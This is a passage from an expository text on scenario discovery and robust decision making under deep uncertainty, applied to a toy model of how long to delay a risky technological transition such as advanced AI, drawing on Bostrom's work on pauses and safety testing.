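In a version of the same example with 400 runs, a first slice contains about 20 runs. Estimating the slice's share of failures from those runs gave a typical error of about six percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points when using 100,000 futures labelled by the substitute model. Labelling more futures does not correct the substitute model's own mistakes, so REDS improves a cut only when those mistakes are smaller than the sampling error they replace. The final rule is as readable as any other box, but the analyst should still test it with fresh runs of the original model.

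### What the comparisons found

In 2008, Lempert, Bryant and Bankes were the first to compare PRIM and CART for scenario discovery, using four simple shapes made of barrels, in three and ten dimensions. They found that PRIM was more interactive and needed less tidying up afterwards, while CART tended to produce many boxes. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* summarises later research and similarly reports that CART often scores better on coverage and density but may need too many regions to be useful.

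In 2026 ter Horst and colleagues repeated the comparison on two two-dimensional shapes with blurred edges, a tilted rectangle and a barbell, using 10,000 points for each. They added HHCART(D), a variant of CART that can make slanted splits.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
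| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. This preference rests on PRIM's simpler description, since CART has the higher f-score on the barbell, 83 percent to PRIM's 79. The slanted method's results did not justify its extra complexity. It needed four weighted inequalities to describe the barbell, and it failed to find the four slanted lines that would have enclosed the rectangle. However, overfitting is hardly a danger with 10,000 points in two dimensions, so the test is weak evidence about studies with a few hundred runs and many inputs.

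The *REDS* benchmark covers that situation. It uses 33 functions with up to 30 inputs, repeats each search 50 times, and scores the boxes on 20,000 new points. The table gives averages for samples of 400 runs. Consistency is the volume that two boxes from different samples share, divided by the total volume they cover.

| Method | Density | Consistency | Inputs limited | Irrelevant inputs limited |
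|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, 5% peeling fraction | 81% | 43% | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| PRIM, tuned peeling fraction | 86% | 47% | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Bagged boxes, tuned | 87% | 45% | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| REDS | 93% | 54% | 3.6 | 0.1 |

Much of the improvement comes from tuning the peeling fraction, which requires no new runs. The analyst tries several values, using four fifths of the data to find boxes, and keeps the value that scores best on the remaining fifth. Bagging adds little further improvement, but REDS adds more. With 400 runs, REDS achieved a higher density than tuned PRIM did with 800. In the benchmark, the overall saving was 50 to 75 percent of the runs.

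Arzamasov and Böhm invented REDS, and many of their test functions are smooth formulas that a statistical model can learn easily. The result on the renewable-energy data is more reassuring. REDS raised density from 84 to 94 percent and consistency from 41 to 61 percent, and it limited 3.8 inputs on average, compared with 4.9 for tuned PRIM. But with a consistency of 61 percent, two samples from the same study can give noticeably different boxes.

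### Which tool to use

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst can solve the model for the boundary | The formula, with a small table of values | Readers have to follow an equation |
| Two or three inputs matter and runs are cheap | A contour plot | Hard to extend to more inputs |
| There are many inputs, and readers need a short rule | PRIM with a tuned peeling fraction | Fits slanted boundaries badly |
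| Readers also want to know where the policy is safe | CART | More regions, which vary between samples |
| One input can compensate for another | Logistic regression or rotated axes | Weighted sums are hard to explain |
| Each run is slow and there are only a few hundred | REDS | Depends on a substitute model |

Scenario discovery is unnecessary for the delay model as it stands. A contour plot with h on one axis, r on the other and one line for each value of V shows the whole boundary, and the 12 numbers in the first table of this section already give most of it. Someone who believes r is 2 percent and V is 1,000 years can read off a hazard limit of 0.52 percent, whereas the two-limit box puts the limit at 1 percent.

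A search is worthwhile when nobody knows which inputs to put on the axes, as in the terrorism insurance study, which had 17 parameters. For other large models too, analysts can use the algorithm to choose the axes and then draw the boundary from new model runs.

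## Testing assumptions the model leaves out

The boundary for the 20-year wait is exact only for the model's equations, which assume that the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls steadily towards zero, that the background hazard stays constant, and that society keeps to its plan. If any of these assumptions is wrong, more runs of the same model will not reveal the resulting failures, because every run uses the same assumptions.

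*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which equations to use, as opposed to doubt about the numbers that go into them. Mogensen and Thorstad add doubt about context, meaning which parts of the world belong in the model, and note that someone can be sure of the numbers but not of the equations. According to *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure*, a review of environmental modelling, many people acknowledge that model structure is the main source of uncertainty in predictions, yet formal analyses have mostly varied parameters and input data. Analysts who rely on one conceptual model therefore tend to understate their uncertainty. Davis and Popper (2019), in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems*, argue that the methods to do better already exist, and that progress depends partly on policymakers demanding them.

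The easiest method is to add a switch, a parameter whose value determines which of several rival structures is active. The search can then treat the choice of structure like any other input (Auping, 2018, *Modelling Uncertainty*). When the rivals are too different to fit in one model, the analyst has to build several models.

However, Steinmann warns that representing structural doubts with parameters, as switches do, makes it harder to distinguish uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that it often cannot. A rule that combines "the hazard is at least 1 percent" with "switch 3 is on" treats both conditions alike, although people may be able to gather evidence only about the first. A two-position switch also assigns half of the futures to each structure, which is no more neutral than any other choice of weights.

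The tests below all assume a very large V and compare the 20-year wait with going now.

### A different starting risk

The simplest omission is variation in the starting transition risk, p0. All 64 futures set it at 20 percent, although people disagree about it at least as much as about the hazard. The table gives the highest hazard at which waiting is at least as good as going now. Its last row covers a case discussed below.

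| Assumption | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 = 5% | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| p0 = 20% (original) | 0.22% | 0.40% | 0.73% | 0.98% |
| p0 = 50% | 0.83% | 1.42% | 2.45% | 3.12% |
| p0 = 20%, but risk levels off at 10% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.38% | 0.51% |

With r at 5 percent, raising p0 from 20 to 50 percent more than triples the acceptable hazard, from 0.73 to 2.45 percent. Waiting looks better when the technology is more dangerous only because going now is so much worse. With h at 0.3 percent, the same increase in p0 lowers the chance of safe arrival after 20 years from 87 to 77 percent.

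In the running example, the wait fails in 14 of the 16 combinations of h and r when p0 is 5 percent, in 9 when it is 20 percent and in 3 when it is 50 percent.

Adding p0 as another axis also changes what the search finds. In the 48 futures, 26 of them failures, PRIM's first trim removes p0 = 50 percent rather than the lowest hazard, under both the simple rule and the more lenient one. At p0 = 20 percent, the rule "h at least 1 percent" captured eight of the nine failures with no false alarms. Across all three starting risks, it captures 19 of 26 with five false alarms. The hazard looked like the dominant cause of failure partly because the analyst had fixed p0, the main competing cause.

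The same equations give the minimum starting risk, p0, that justifies waiting at each hazard, h. With r at 5 percent, waiting is better than going now if p0 is above 9 percent when h is 0.3 percent, and above 26 percent when h is 1 percent. Two people who put p0 at 15 and 40 percent would therefore both favor waiting at the lower hazard, but only the person with the higher estimate would favor it at the higher hazard.

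### Progress that runs out

In the original model, patient work can bring the transition risk as close to zero as anyone likes. Researchers may instead solve the easier problems and then get stuck. To represent this, replace the formula for the risk after T years with

p(T) = f + (p0 − f) × exp(−rT)

where f is a level the risk approaches but never reaches. Setting f to zero restores the original model, so f works as a switch with intermediate positions.

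If f is 10 percent, the wait fails in one more of the 16 futures, the one with h at 0.3 percent and r at 2 percent. There the risk falls only to 16.7 percent instead of 13.4 percent, and the chance of safe arrival is 78.4 percent instead of 81.6 percent. The last row of the table shows that the acceptable hazard falls by about half at every rate of progress, but the grid of futures is too coarse for the number of failures to reflect most of this change.

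The result also depends on the form of the limit. Suppose the risk falls at its original rate until it reaches 10 percent, then stops falling. At r = 2 percent, it would still be above 10 percent after 20 years, so the limit would have no effect and the wait would pass. "The risk cannot fall below 10 percent" fits both versions, but they give different results in this future. An analyst who hears this claim from an expert should ask whether progress would slow gradually or continue at its normal rate until it stopped.

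### When safety progress is fastest

Bostrom expects the rate of progress to change for another reason. Before the technology exists (Phase 1), safety researchers can study only its precursors and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Once it exists but nobody has deployed it (Phase 2), they can test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use its abilities in their own research. He expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns, and divides Phase 2 into four parts:

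| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d | Indefinite | 2% |

At these rates, the risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. With the slower version of phase 2c, halving it again takes another 27 years.

If the technology in the running example already exists and safety work follows this schedule, with h at 0.3 percent, the 20-year wait reduces the transition risk from 20 to 6.1 percent. The chance of safe arrival is then 88.4 percent, compared with 80 percent for going now. But a wait of only 16 months gives 89.2 percent, and the best wait, about six years, gives 90.2 percent. Someone who compared the 20-year wait only with going now would therefore accept a wait more than three times as long as the best one.

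If the technology does not exist yet, society can choose how to divide the 20 years between Phase 1, before it exists, and Phase 2, after it exists but before it is deployed. Suppose progress in Phase 1 is 5 percent a year. Spending all 20 years in Phase 1 and then deploying at once leaves a risk of 7.2 percent. Building the technology immediately and holding it back for 20 years leaves 6.1 percent. Spending the first 18.7 years in Phase 1 and the last 16 months in Phase 2 leaves 4.0 percent, for the same total exposure to the hazard. On these assumptions, a long delay should always include some time in Phase 2.

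Bostrom also asks whether society should hurry through Phase 1. If the initial risk is 20 percent and the technology would normally arrive in five years, the best policy in his model is to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 95 percent, the best policy is to use the full five years and then pause for another five. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to be swift depends heavily on his choice to count only people now alive and to discount their future.

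Bostrom gives plausible reasons for the burst of progress, but no measurements. The best pauses he reports are very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, exactly the points where he assumes progress slows. His eight scenarios vary phases 1 and 2c but use the same lengths and rates for phases 2a and 2b. A search for failures should vary those too, and include a case with no burst.

### A hazard that changes during the wait

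The background hazard may also change, perhaps because of the technology itself. Bostrom models two cases in which mortality changes at the start of Phase 2. In one it doubles, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 a year. In the other it collapses to 1 in 1,400, the rate he expects after a successful launch. These are the best pauses if the technology is available now, with the slower version of phase 2c and a 3 percent discount rate:

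| Initial risk | Mortality unchanged | Mortality doubles | Mortality collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years |

The collapse matters most when the initial risk is high. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the pauses in the last column grow to between 5 and 41 years, so they are short largely because of discounting.

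Bostrom considers a sudden change for the worse more likely than one for the better. Systems just short of full capability could spread biological weapons or help to start a major war, while new medicines must go through long trials. He makes an exception for anti-ageing treatments, which could justify a much longer wait as soon as people could foresee them. If everyone knew that mortality would fall by 90 percent five years from now, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

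An anti-ageing treatment would hardly affect the running example, which measures only whether humanity survives. A war or an engineered pandemic could affect both measures.

For a fixed wait and a very large V, only the average hazard over the 20 years matters. With r at 5 percent, the wait fails if that average exceeds 0.73 percent. A hazard that doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 percent therefore cannot make it fail, whenever the doubling happens. Five years at 2 percent, with 0.3 percent in the other 15, would lower the chance of safe arrival to 80.1 percent and remove nearly all of the wait's advantage over going now. With r at 2 percent, the limit falls to 0.40 percent, and a doubling from 0.3 percent makes the wait fail if it comes within the first 13 years.

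With r at 5 percent, the wait fails if the hazard stays at 1 percent but passes if it drops to 0.1 percent by year 14. An analyst who keeps h as a single input should therefore define it as the average over the whole wait, because people asked for "the hazard" may otherwise give today's value.

### Pauses that do not hold

So far, society has waited 20 years because that was the plan. In practice a rival may continue in secret, or a new government may abandon the agreement. Suppose that, with probability q, the pause achieves nothing and the transition happens in year 20 anyway, with a risk of b. Waiting is then worse than going now if

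q > (1 − p − 0.8 × exp(20h)) / (b − p)

where p is the transition risk after 20 years if the pause holds. The table gives the limit on q for three values of b. Its last column covers the opposite problem, a pause that never ends.

| Future | b = 20% | b = 40% | b = 60% | Pause becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1%, r = 5% | 87% | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| h = 0.3%, r = 5% | 61% | 24% | 15% | 8% |
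| h = 0.3%, r = 2% | 25% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

If b is 40 percent, twice today's risk, the wait in the reference case (h at 0.3 percent, r at 5 percent) fails once the chance of a breakdown exceeds about 24 percent. The limit rises to 34 percent if the hazard h is 0.1 percent. If progress is slow instead, with r at 2 percent and h still at 0.3 percent, the limit drops to 6 percent. Few people could confidently promise that a 20-year agreement had a 94 percent chance of holding, so in the slow-progress case the argument for waiting depends more on politics than on safety research.

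The date of the breakdown matters much less than the risk at that point. If the reference-case pause broke down in year 5 instead of year 20, the limit would rise only from 24 to 26 percent.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He gives no probabilities, but most of his examples correspond to a particular part of the delay model:

| What goes wrong | What changes in the model |
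|---|---|
| Work moves underground, to less cooperative states or into the military | The transition risk is higher when the transition comes |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends | The same |
| Rules turn into box-ticking, or safety researchers lose influence | r falls |
| Rivalry or recession increases conflict, and existing AI remains dangerous | h rises |
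| Enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarianism | V falls |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | The transition never happens |

The chance of a permanent pause has the lowest limit in every future tested, because a society that never makes the transition loses all of the transition's value. In the reference case, an 8 percent chance of a permanent pause is enough to make waiting worse than making the transition now. That result depends on a very large V. Someone who thinks life after the transition would be only slightly better than life now would see little loss in a permanent pause.

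Bostrom's list also includes a pause that comes too early. If people decide it was pointless, they may refuse another one later, when it would do more good. A model that allows only one pause cannot represent this, because it has no later pause for people to refuse.

He does not conclude that every pause is a bad idea. Even an unsuccessful campaign for one might attract money to safety research. He is relatively favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator or enforcement system, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also sees a case for limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. A worldwide ban with effective verification could avoid the shift into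 military work that a national ban with a security exemption might cause, but he thinks the worldwide ban would be more likely to become permanent.

These arguments give limited support to a 20-year wait. Bostrom measures the leading developer's advantage in months, and the agreements he favours are short. Only a government ban or a worldwide prohibition could plausibly last two decades, and he considers these types the most likely to outlive their purpose. The value of q therefore probably depends on T, so an analyst who varies the length of the wait should not hold q constant.

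### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Each of these tests began with a doubt that someone had thought to raise. Philosophers and economists use the term *unawareness* for cases in which a decision maker has not conceived of a relevant possibility. Mogensen and Thorstad credit RDM with reducing unawareness, because analysts run a wide range of futures and encourage participants to propose new strategies, but some always remains. They also consider the argument that a policy which does well across the known futures is more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, and are not sure they would endorse it. The delay model gives a reason to doubt this argument, because a 20-year wait that does well against every listed hazard still leaves 20 years in which an unlisted one could occur.

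Bankes, in *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, proposes working with ensembles of alternative models because real institutions face changes nobody can forecast in detail. *How to Explore and Manage the Future?* suggests deliberately altering the structures that most affect a model's behaviour. In the delay model, the starting risk and the chance of a broken pause would be among the first to alter.

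Analysts can also model the effect of a surprise without knowing its cause. *From Modelling Uncertain Surprises to Simulating Black Swans* (Pruyt, 2015) adds switches and sudden events to simulations. One simplified model of Ebola vaccine development includes a "lucky strike", a discovery that arrives in an uncertain year from an unspecified source. In separate models of the 2014 outbreak in West Africa, including surprises such as superspreading at funerals narrowed the forecast from 18,000–95,000 cases to 18,000–50,000. This is a useful improvement, but those events had already happened, so the result is weak evidence that analysts can prepare for surprises nobody has seen.

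An analyst can do the equivalent for the delay model by calculating how much value waiting could lose before going now became the better choice, without having to identify a cause. In the reference case, waiting beats going now by 87.2 to 80 percent, so losing more than about 8 percent of its value would reverse the result if going now were unaffected. With r at 2 percent, a loss of only 2 percent would be enough. This margin doesn't measure how likely such a loss is, and surprises can also favour waiting, as an unexpected breakthrough in safety would.

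Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of futures to test. Three starting risks, two forms of progress, three hazard paths and four probabilities of a broken pause would turn the 64 futures into 4,608. A computer can run the delay model that many times in seconds, but a slow simulation would need a method for selecting which runs to do. Pruyt recommends adaptive sampling, which concentrates on the parts of the uncertainty space that produce the most interesting behaviour.

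Every model in a larger ensemble can still omit the same thing, especially if the same people wrote them all. *A framework for dealing with uncertainty due to model structure* therefore asks analysts to consider how well their models represent the whole range of plausible ones, which they cannot determine by adding more runs. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the usual methods in the economics of climate policy give, at best, an optimistic lower bound on the true uncertainty. If that also applies to a delay, decision makers should expect at least the failures shown on the map.

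## What the map adds to a single robust choice

A decision maker who must choose a date could skip the search for failures and choose a robust optimum instead. We can compare the two approaches using delays of 0, 5, 20 and 50 years across the 16 combinations of h and r, with today's transition risk at 20 percent. V is again very large, so only the chance of safe arrival matters. A delay's regret is the number of percentage points by which its chance of safe arrival falls short of that of the best of the four delays in the same future.

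### Choosing a date by its largest regret

| Delay | Largest regret | Where it occurs | Futures with regret above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 15 points | h = 0.1%, r = 10% | 5 of 16 |
| 5 years | 10 points | h = 0.1%, r = 5% | 6 of 16 |
| 20 years | 24 points | h = 2%, r = 1% | 6 of 16 |
| 50 years | 48 points | h = 2%, r = 1% | 9 of 16 |

The minimax regret rule, which keeps the largest regret as small as possible, picks five years. In the worst future for that choice, waiting five years gives an 84.0 percent chance of safe arrival and waiting 50 years gives 93.6 percent. Allowing any date would change the choice only slightly, to about six and a half years, with a largest regret of 8.6 points.

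This answer depends on the extremes of the grid. If the analyst left out the 2 percent hazard and the 1 percent rate of progress, the rule would switch to 20 years, whose largest regret would be 9.1 points, compared with 9.6 for five years. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly object that rules that judge an option only by its worst expected result, or by its worst and best, give extreme assumptions too much weight and ignore the moderate ones in between.

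### Two regions with opposite remedies

Now map the five-year delay. Each cell gives its regret in percentage points, followed by the best of the four delays in that future.

| h | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0; 50 years | 6.6; 50 years | 9.6; 50 years | 7.9; 20 years |
| 0.3% | 0.2; go now | 0.9; 20 years | 4.1; 20 years | 5.1; 20 years |
| 1% | 3.0; go now | 2.1; go now | 0; 5 years | 0; 5 years |
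| 2% | 6.7; go now | 5.9; go now | 3.6; go now | 0.5; go now |

If a regret above 5 points counts as failure, the five-year delay fails in six futures. In four of them, the hazard is low and progress is faster (h is 0.1 percent and r is at least 2 percent, or h is 0.3 percent and r is 10 percent), so society should wait longer. In the other two, h is 2 percent and r is at most 2 percent, so society should make the transition now. The delay fails in the same six futures if the analyst measures regret against the best possible date instead of the best of the four options.

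A decision maker who knows only that the answer is a five-year wait, with a largest regret of 10 points, cannot see that waiting longer would make the result worse in the two futures where the hazard is highest. They might add a few years as a precaution, because the 10 points come from a future in which the wait is too short.

A careless search could give the same false impression. On these 16 futures, PRIM first finds the box where h is 0.1 percent and r is at least 2 percent, which contains three of the six failures and no successes. An analyst who stopped there would conclude that five years is simply too short. It is safer to label each failure "too short" or "too long" and search for each group separately.

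Opposite failures also occur in real planning. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a 2007 study by Groves and Lempert of water supply on California's South Coast, with 16 uncertain inputs and 24 possible strategies. They tested the strategy that looked best under the state's demand projections, and counted it as failing wherever another strategy beat it by more than a set amount. The search produced two boxes: "Soft Landing", where the strategy invests too much and leaves the region with excess supply, and "Rapid Growth", where it invests too little. A single robustness score would have combined these two problems.

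### A review at year five

The map suggests a plan beyond the original four, in which society waits five years and then reviews the evidence. If h is at most 0.3 percent and r is at least 2 percent, it keeps waiting until year 20. Otherwise, it makes the transition at once.

Under this plan, the number of failing futures falls from six to two, and the largest regret falls from 10 to 7 points. The plan is at least as good as the fixed five-year delay in all 16 futures and better in six. It is therefore preferable to the five-year delay whatever probabilities are assigned to the futures, provided h and r are measured correctly at the review.

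Lempert and colleagues report a similar gain for the Californian water agency mentioned earlier. Its plan failed only when three conditions coincided: less rain, less water reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The analysts kept the plan's early investments but had the agency check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if it passed a set threshold. This change alone cut failures from nearly 120 in 200 cases to about 30, which was most of the agency's improvement.

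Those figures come from simulations, and the water agency could measure supply and demand, whereas a society delaying a transition could not measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Surviving for a few years is only weak evidence that the chance is low. Suppose people initially think that yearly hazards of 0.3 and 2 percent are equally likely. Society has a 98.5 percent chance of surviving five years at the lower hazard and a 90.5 percent chance at the higher one, so five safe years would reduce the probability of the higher hazard only from 50 to 48 percent. The review would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, the number of states with nuclear weapons, or how easily a small group could make a dangerous pathogen.

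The rate of progress is no easier to measure. After five years, the transition risk would be 19.0 percent if r is 1 percent, 18.1 percent if r is 2 percent, and 15.6 percent if r is 5 percent. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes a test 80 percent of the time and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time. He notes that such tests can separate clearly terrible systems from the rest but usually cannot tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and the review plan requires detecting smaller differences than that.

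The plan hardly depends on r. If society continues to year 20 whenever h is at most 0.3 percent, regardless of r, there are still two failures and the largest regret is still 7 points. Dropping the condition on r changes regret in only two futures, both with r at 1 percent, lowering it by 1.4 points in one and raising it by 1.0 in the other. A monitoring programme with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on the hazard.

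Underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it. With r at 5 percent, continuing to year 20 when the hazard is 2 percent lowers the chance of safe arrival by 14 percentage points, while stopping at year five when the hazard is 0.3 percent lowers it by only 4. At the year-five review, continuing is better than stopping only if the probability of the higher hazard is below about 21 percent. In this model, inconclusive evidence at year five is therefore a reason to stop waiting.

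### Signposts before the review

The two remaining failures have h at 2 percent and r at 1 or 2 percent. A review at year five cannot repair them, because the damage comes from the first five years of waiting. Regret passes 5 points after about 3.7 years when r is 1 percent, and after about 4.2 years when r is 2 percent. A signpost has to trigger the transition before then.

Suppose society could recognise a 2 percent hazard at year two and went ahead immediately. No future would then fail, and the largest regret across the 16 would be about 3 points. But an early exit is irreversible, and a false alarm would throw away the benefits of the longer wait. If the hazard is either 0.3 or 2 percent, and the review at year five will identify it correctly, the evidence needed at year two depends on how fast the transition risk is falling:

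- With r at 2 percent, leaving at year two is better if the probability of the higher hazard is above about 26 percent.
- With r at 5 percent, that probability has to exceed about 71 percent.

Slow progress in safety work therefore matters more for this early signpost than for the year-five review. A dangerous world alone is a weak reason to transition early if safety work is going well.

Planners can write such rules down before the delay begins. Helgeson describes Adaptive Policymaking, a method that Kwakkel and colleagues illustrated in 2010 with Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. The airport could pay for noise insulation immediately, because a new runway was certain to increase noise. It could recruit a wider range of airlines to hedge against its main carrier moving to Paris. It could also monitor aircraft emissions and, if they rose by more than 10 percent, raise landing fees for the dirtiest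 planes. Like that last rule, a delay policy needs a measurable quantity, a threshold and an action fixed in advance, and the measurable quantity is the hardest to supply.

Planners may also be able to respond to a high hazard in ways other than an early transition. At h = 2 percent and r = 1 percent, going now has zero regret among the four delays but still carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, warns that an option can rank first and still lead to a bad outcome, because every alternative may be bad. In that case planners should look for a new option. Here, that might be a programme to reduce the background hazard, which the model does not include as a lever.

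### How likely the higher hazard has to be

People can also use the map to see how confident they need to be to prefer one delay to another. In the earlier simplified case, with r at 5 percent and a hazard of either 0.3 or 2 percent, waiting 20 years is better than going now if q, the probability of the higher hazard, is below about 29 percent.

Two people who put q at 5 and 25 percent disagree considerably, but both should prefer waiting 20 years to going now.

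Adding the other delays changes the advice around that threshold. The 50-year delay is never the best of the four in this case, but the five-year delay often is:

| r | Wait 20 years if q is | Wait 5 years if q is | Go now if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | never | any value |
| 2% | below 5% | 5% to 10% | above 10% |
| 5% | below 22% | 22% to 47% | above 47% |
| 10% | below 26% | 26% to 93% | above 93% |

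When r is 5 percent and q is 29 percent, going now and waiting 20 years both give about 80 percent, while waiting five years gives 81.2 percent. People arguing for either of the first two options could easily miss this compromise.

Popper presents a similar comparison of four plans, adapted from a 2009 RAND study of natural gas in Israel's energy supply. The chart plots each plan's regret against the odds of a stressful scenario, from 100 to 1 against it to 100 to 1 in its favour. One plan does well when the scenario is unlikely and another when it is likely. A third, perhaps a hybrid of those two, is second best across most of that range. Popper considers it the robust candidate because it never does very badly, but looking for the optimum in two or three scenarios would probably have ruled it out. The five-year delay is the robust candidate in the running example, but it is also the best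 choice for a wide range of q.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert mapped how the best climate policy depended on the chance of high climate damage and the chance that the economy departs from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Combining carbon taxes with technology subsidies was better than taxes alone when both chances were moderate or large.

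Thresholds also make the experts' task easier. In Helgeson's example of greater Boston's reservoirs, analysts worked out which changes in temperature and rainfall would push the supply below 95 percent reliability. Climate scientists then had to judge only how likely the climate was to cross that line, rather than forecast it in detail. In the delay example, experts need not agree on a full distribution for the hazard. If r is 5 percent, they only need to say whether q is below 22 percent, above 47 percent, or in between, because the decision depends on which range q falls in. They may still disagree about the range.

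### Why not use best guesses?

The philosopher John Broome would consider much of this unnecessary. In a 2012 book on climate policy, quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, he accepts that the evidence does not fix precise probabilities but still advises policymakers to maximise expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Someone eventually has to choose a date, and any choice can be criticised for the probabilities it seems to imply.

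Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a policy that is best under one set of guesses may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others that the evidence also allows. In the delay example, the best choice differs between two defensible sets of probabilities. If all 16 futures are equally likely, the five-year delay has the highest expected chance of safe arrival, at 80.4 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for going now. If the four hazards have probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent, with r still evenly spread, the 20-year delay is best, at 83.3 percent.

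Broome could still answer that people should think harder about the weights. A better defence of the map is that it helps people find better options. Expected value can only rank the policies on the list, and the review plan was not on the list until someone saw that the five-year delay fails in two opposite ways. With accurate readings, the review plan scores 82.1 percent under the equal weights and 84.9 percent under the others, more than any fixed delay in either case. A follower of Broome therefore has reason to draw the map first and then maximise expected value.

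### Whether value-of-information analysis already does this

A decision analyst could object that value-of-information analysis, an established method, would also have found the review plan. The method calculates how much a decision would improve if people learned something before making it. The table gives the expected chance of safe arrival when society chooses the best of the four delays with the information available. The last row is for the review plan.

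| What society learns | Equal weights | Hazards weighted 40, 40, 15 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| r, before choosing | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| h, before choosing | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Both, before choosing | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| Both, at year five | 82.1% | 84.9% |

This is a strong objection. The table shows directly that learning the hazard is worth three to four times as much as learning the rate of progress, whereas the map showed this only after some experimenting with the review rule. The table also measures how much the information is worth, which a map cannot do. With equal weights, learning h before starting is worth 3.4 percentage points, so a study that delayed the decision for years could lose more than it gained.

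But the calculation needs probabilities for the futures, a list of policies and a description of what people might learn. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may disagree about the probabilities and may have overlooked some policies or some of what people might learn. In this example, h ranks above r under both sets of weights, so the parties could accept that ranking without agreeing on which set to use. When a ranking changes with the weights, the analyst can combine the two methods by varying the weights and mapping where the ranking changes.

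Bostrom's model of safety testing is the closest published example for a risky transition. The decision maker considers it equally likely that the technology's risk when it first becomes available is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, a new test gives some evidence about how much remains. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing raises the expected value in the model, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch.

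Bostrom concludes that once tests can provide such information, people should look for a policy that responds to evidence rather than one best date. This supports the review plan in principle. The gains he reports look small in percentage terms, partly, he says, because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing helps only if decision makers are willing and able to act on the results. But his model takes the seven risk levels and their equal probabilities as given, so it cannot show which of its assumptions would make the policy fail.

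### Framing a decision and making it

A map of failures does not identify the best policy, which may disappoint an official who has to sign an order. RAND's analysts accept this limit. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three colleagues state that "RDM does not determine the best strategy" and that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider.

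Helgeson argues that these methods mainly contribute by helping people structure, or frame, a decision, and that critics who look for a decision rule in them overlook this. Decision theory usually starts with a table of possible actions (rows), possible states of the world (columns), and consequences (cells), and its rules select a row. In practice, people first have to frame the decision by choosing the rows and columns. Scenario discovery supplies the columns by grouping thousands of futures into a few states that matter for a policy. Seeing where the policy fails then helps people think of new actions to add as rows.

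For the delay example, the map of the five-year delay produces this table, in which each cell gives the range of chances of safe arrival:

| Policy | h at most 0.3%, r at least 2% | h = 2%, r at most 2% | All other futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wait 5 years | 81–87% | 73–74% | 76–84% |
| Wait 20 years | 82–95% | 56–58% | 62–82% |
| Wait 50 years | 80–95% | 32–34% | 36–84% |
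| Review at year 5 | 82–95% | 73–74% | 76–84% |

Three columns are much easier to discuss than 16 futures, but they hide some of the differences. The last column is reasonably informative about the five-year delay, but for the 50-year delay it combines a good result with a disastrous one. Helgeson observes that such a partition favours the policy the analyst started with, whereas decision theorists normally expect a framing to treat all the options alike. Analysts usually respond by repeating the analysis with other starting policies. This gives decision makers several views of the same problem, though many theorists would want a single final one.

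Coarse columns have the same drawback in larger studies. In the South Coast water study, 39 percent of the runs inside the "Rapid Growth" box met the goal, and a quarter of all failures lay outside both boxes. A decision maker who treated the boxes as exact states of the world would be wrong fairly often.

Framing a decision also affects the choice that follows. Mogensen and Thorstad consider it misguided to separate the two cleanly, because any tool that highlights some information must assume something about what makes a decision good. The 5-point limit in the delay example is such an assumption. With a 10-point limit, the five-year delay would have had no failures, and there would have been no reason to redesign it.

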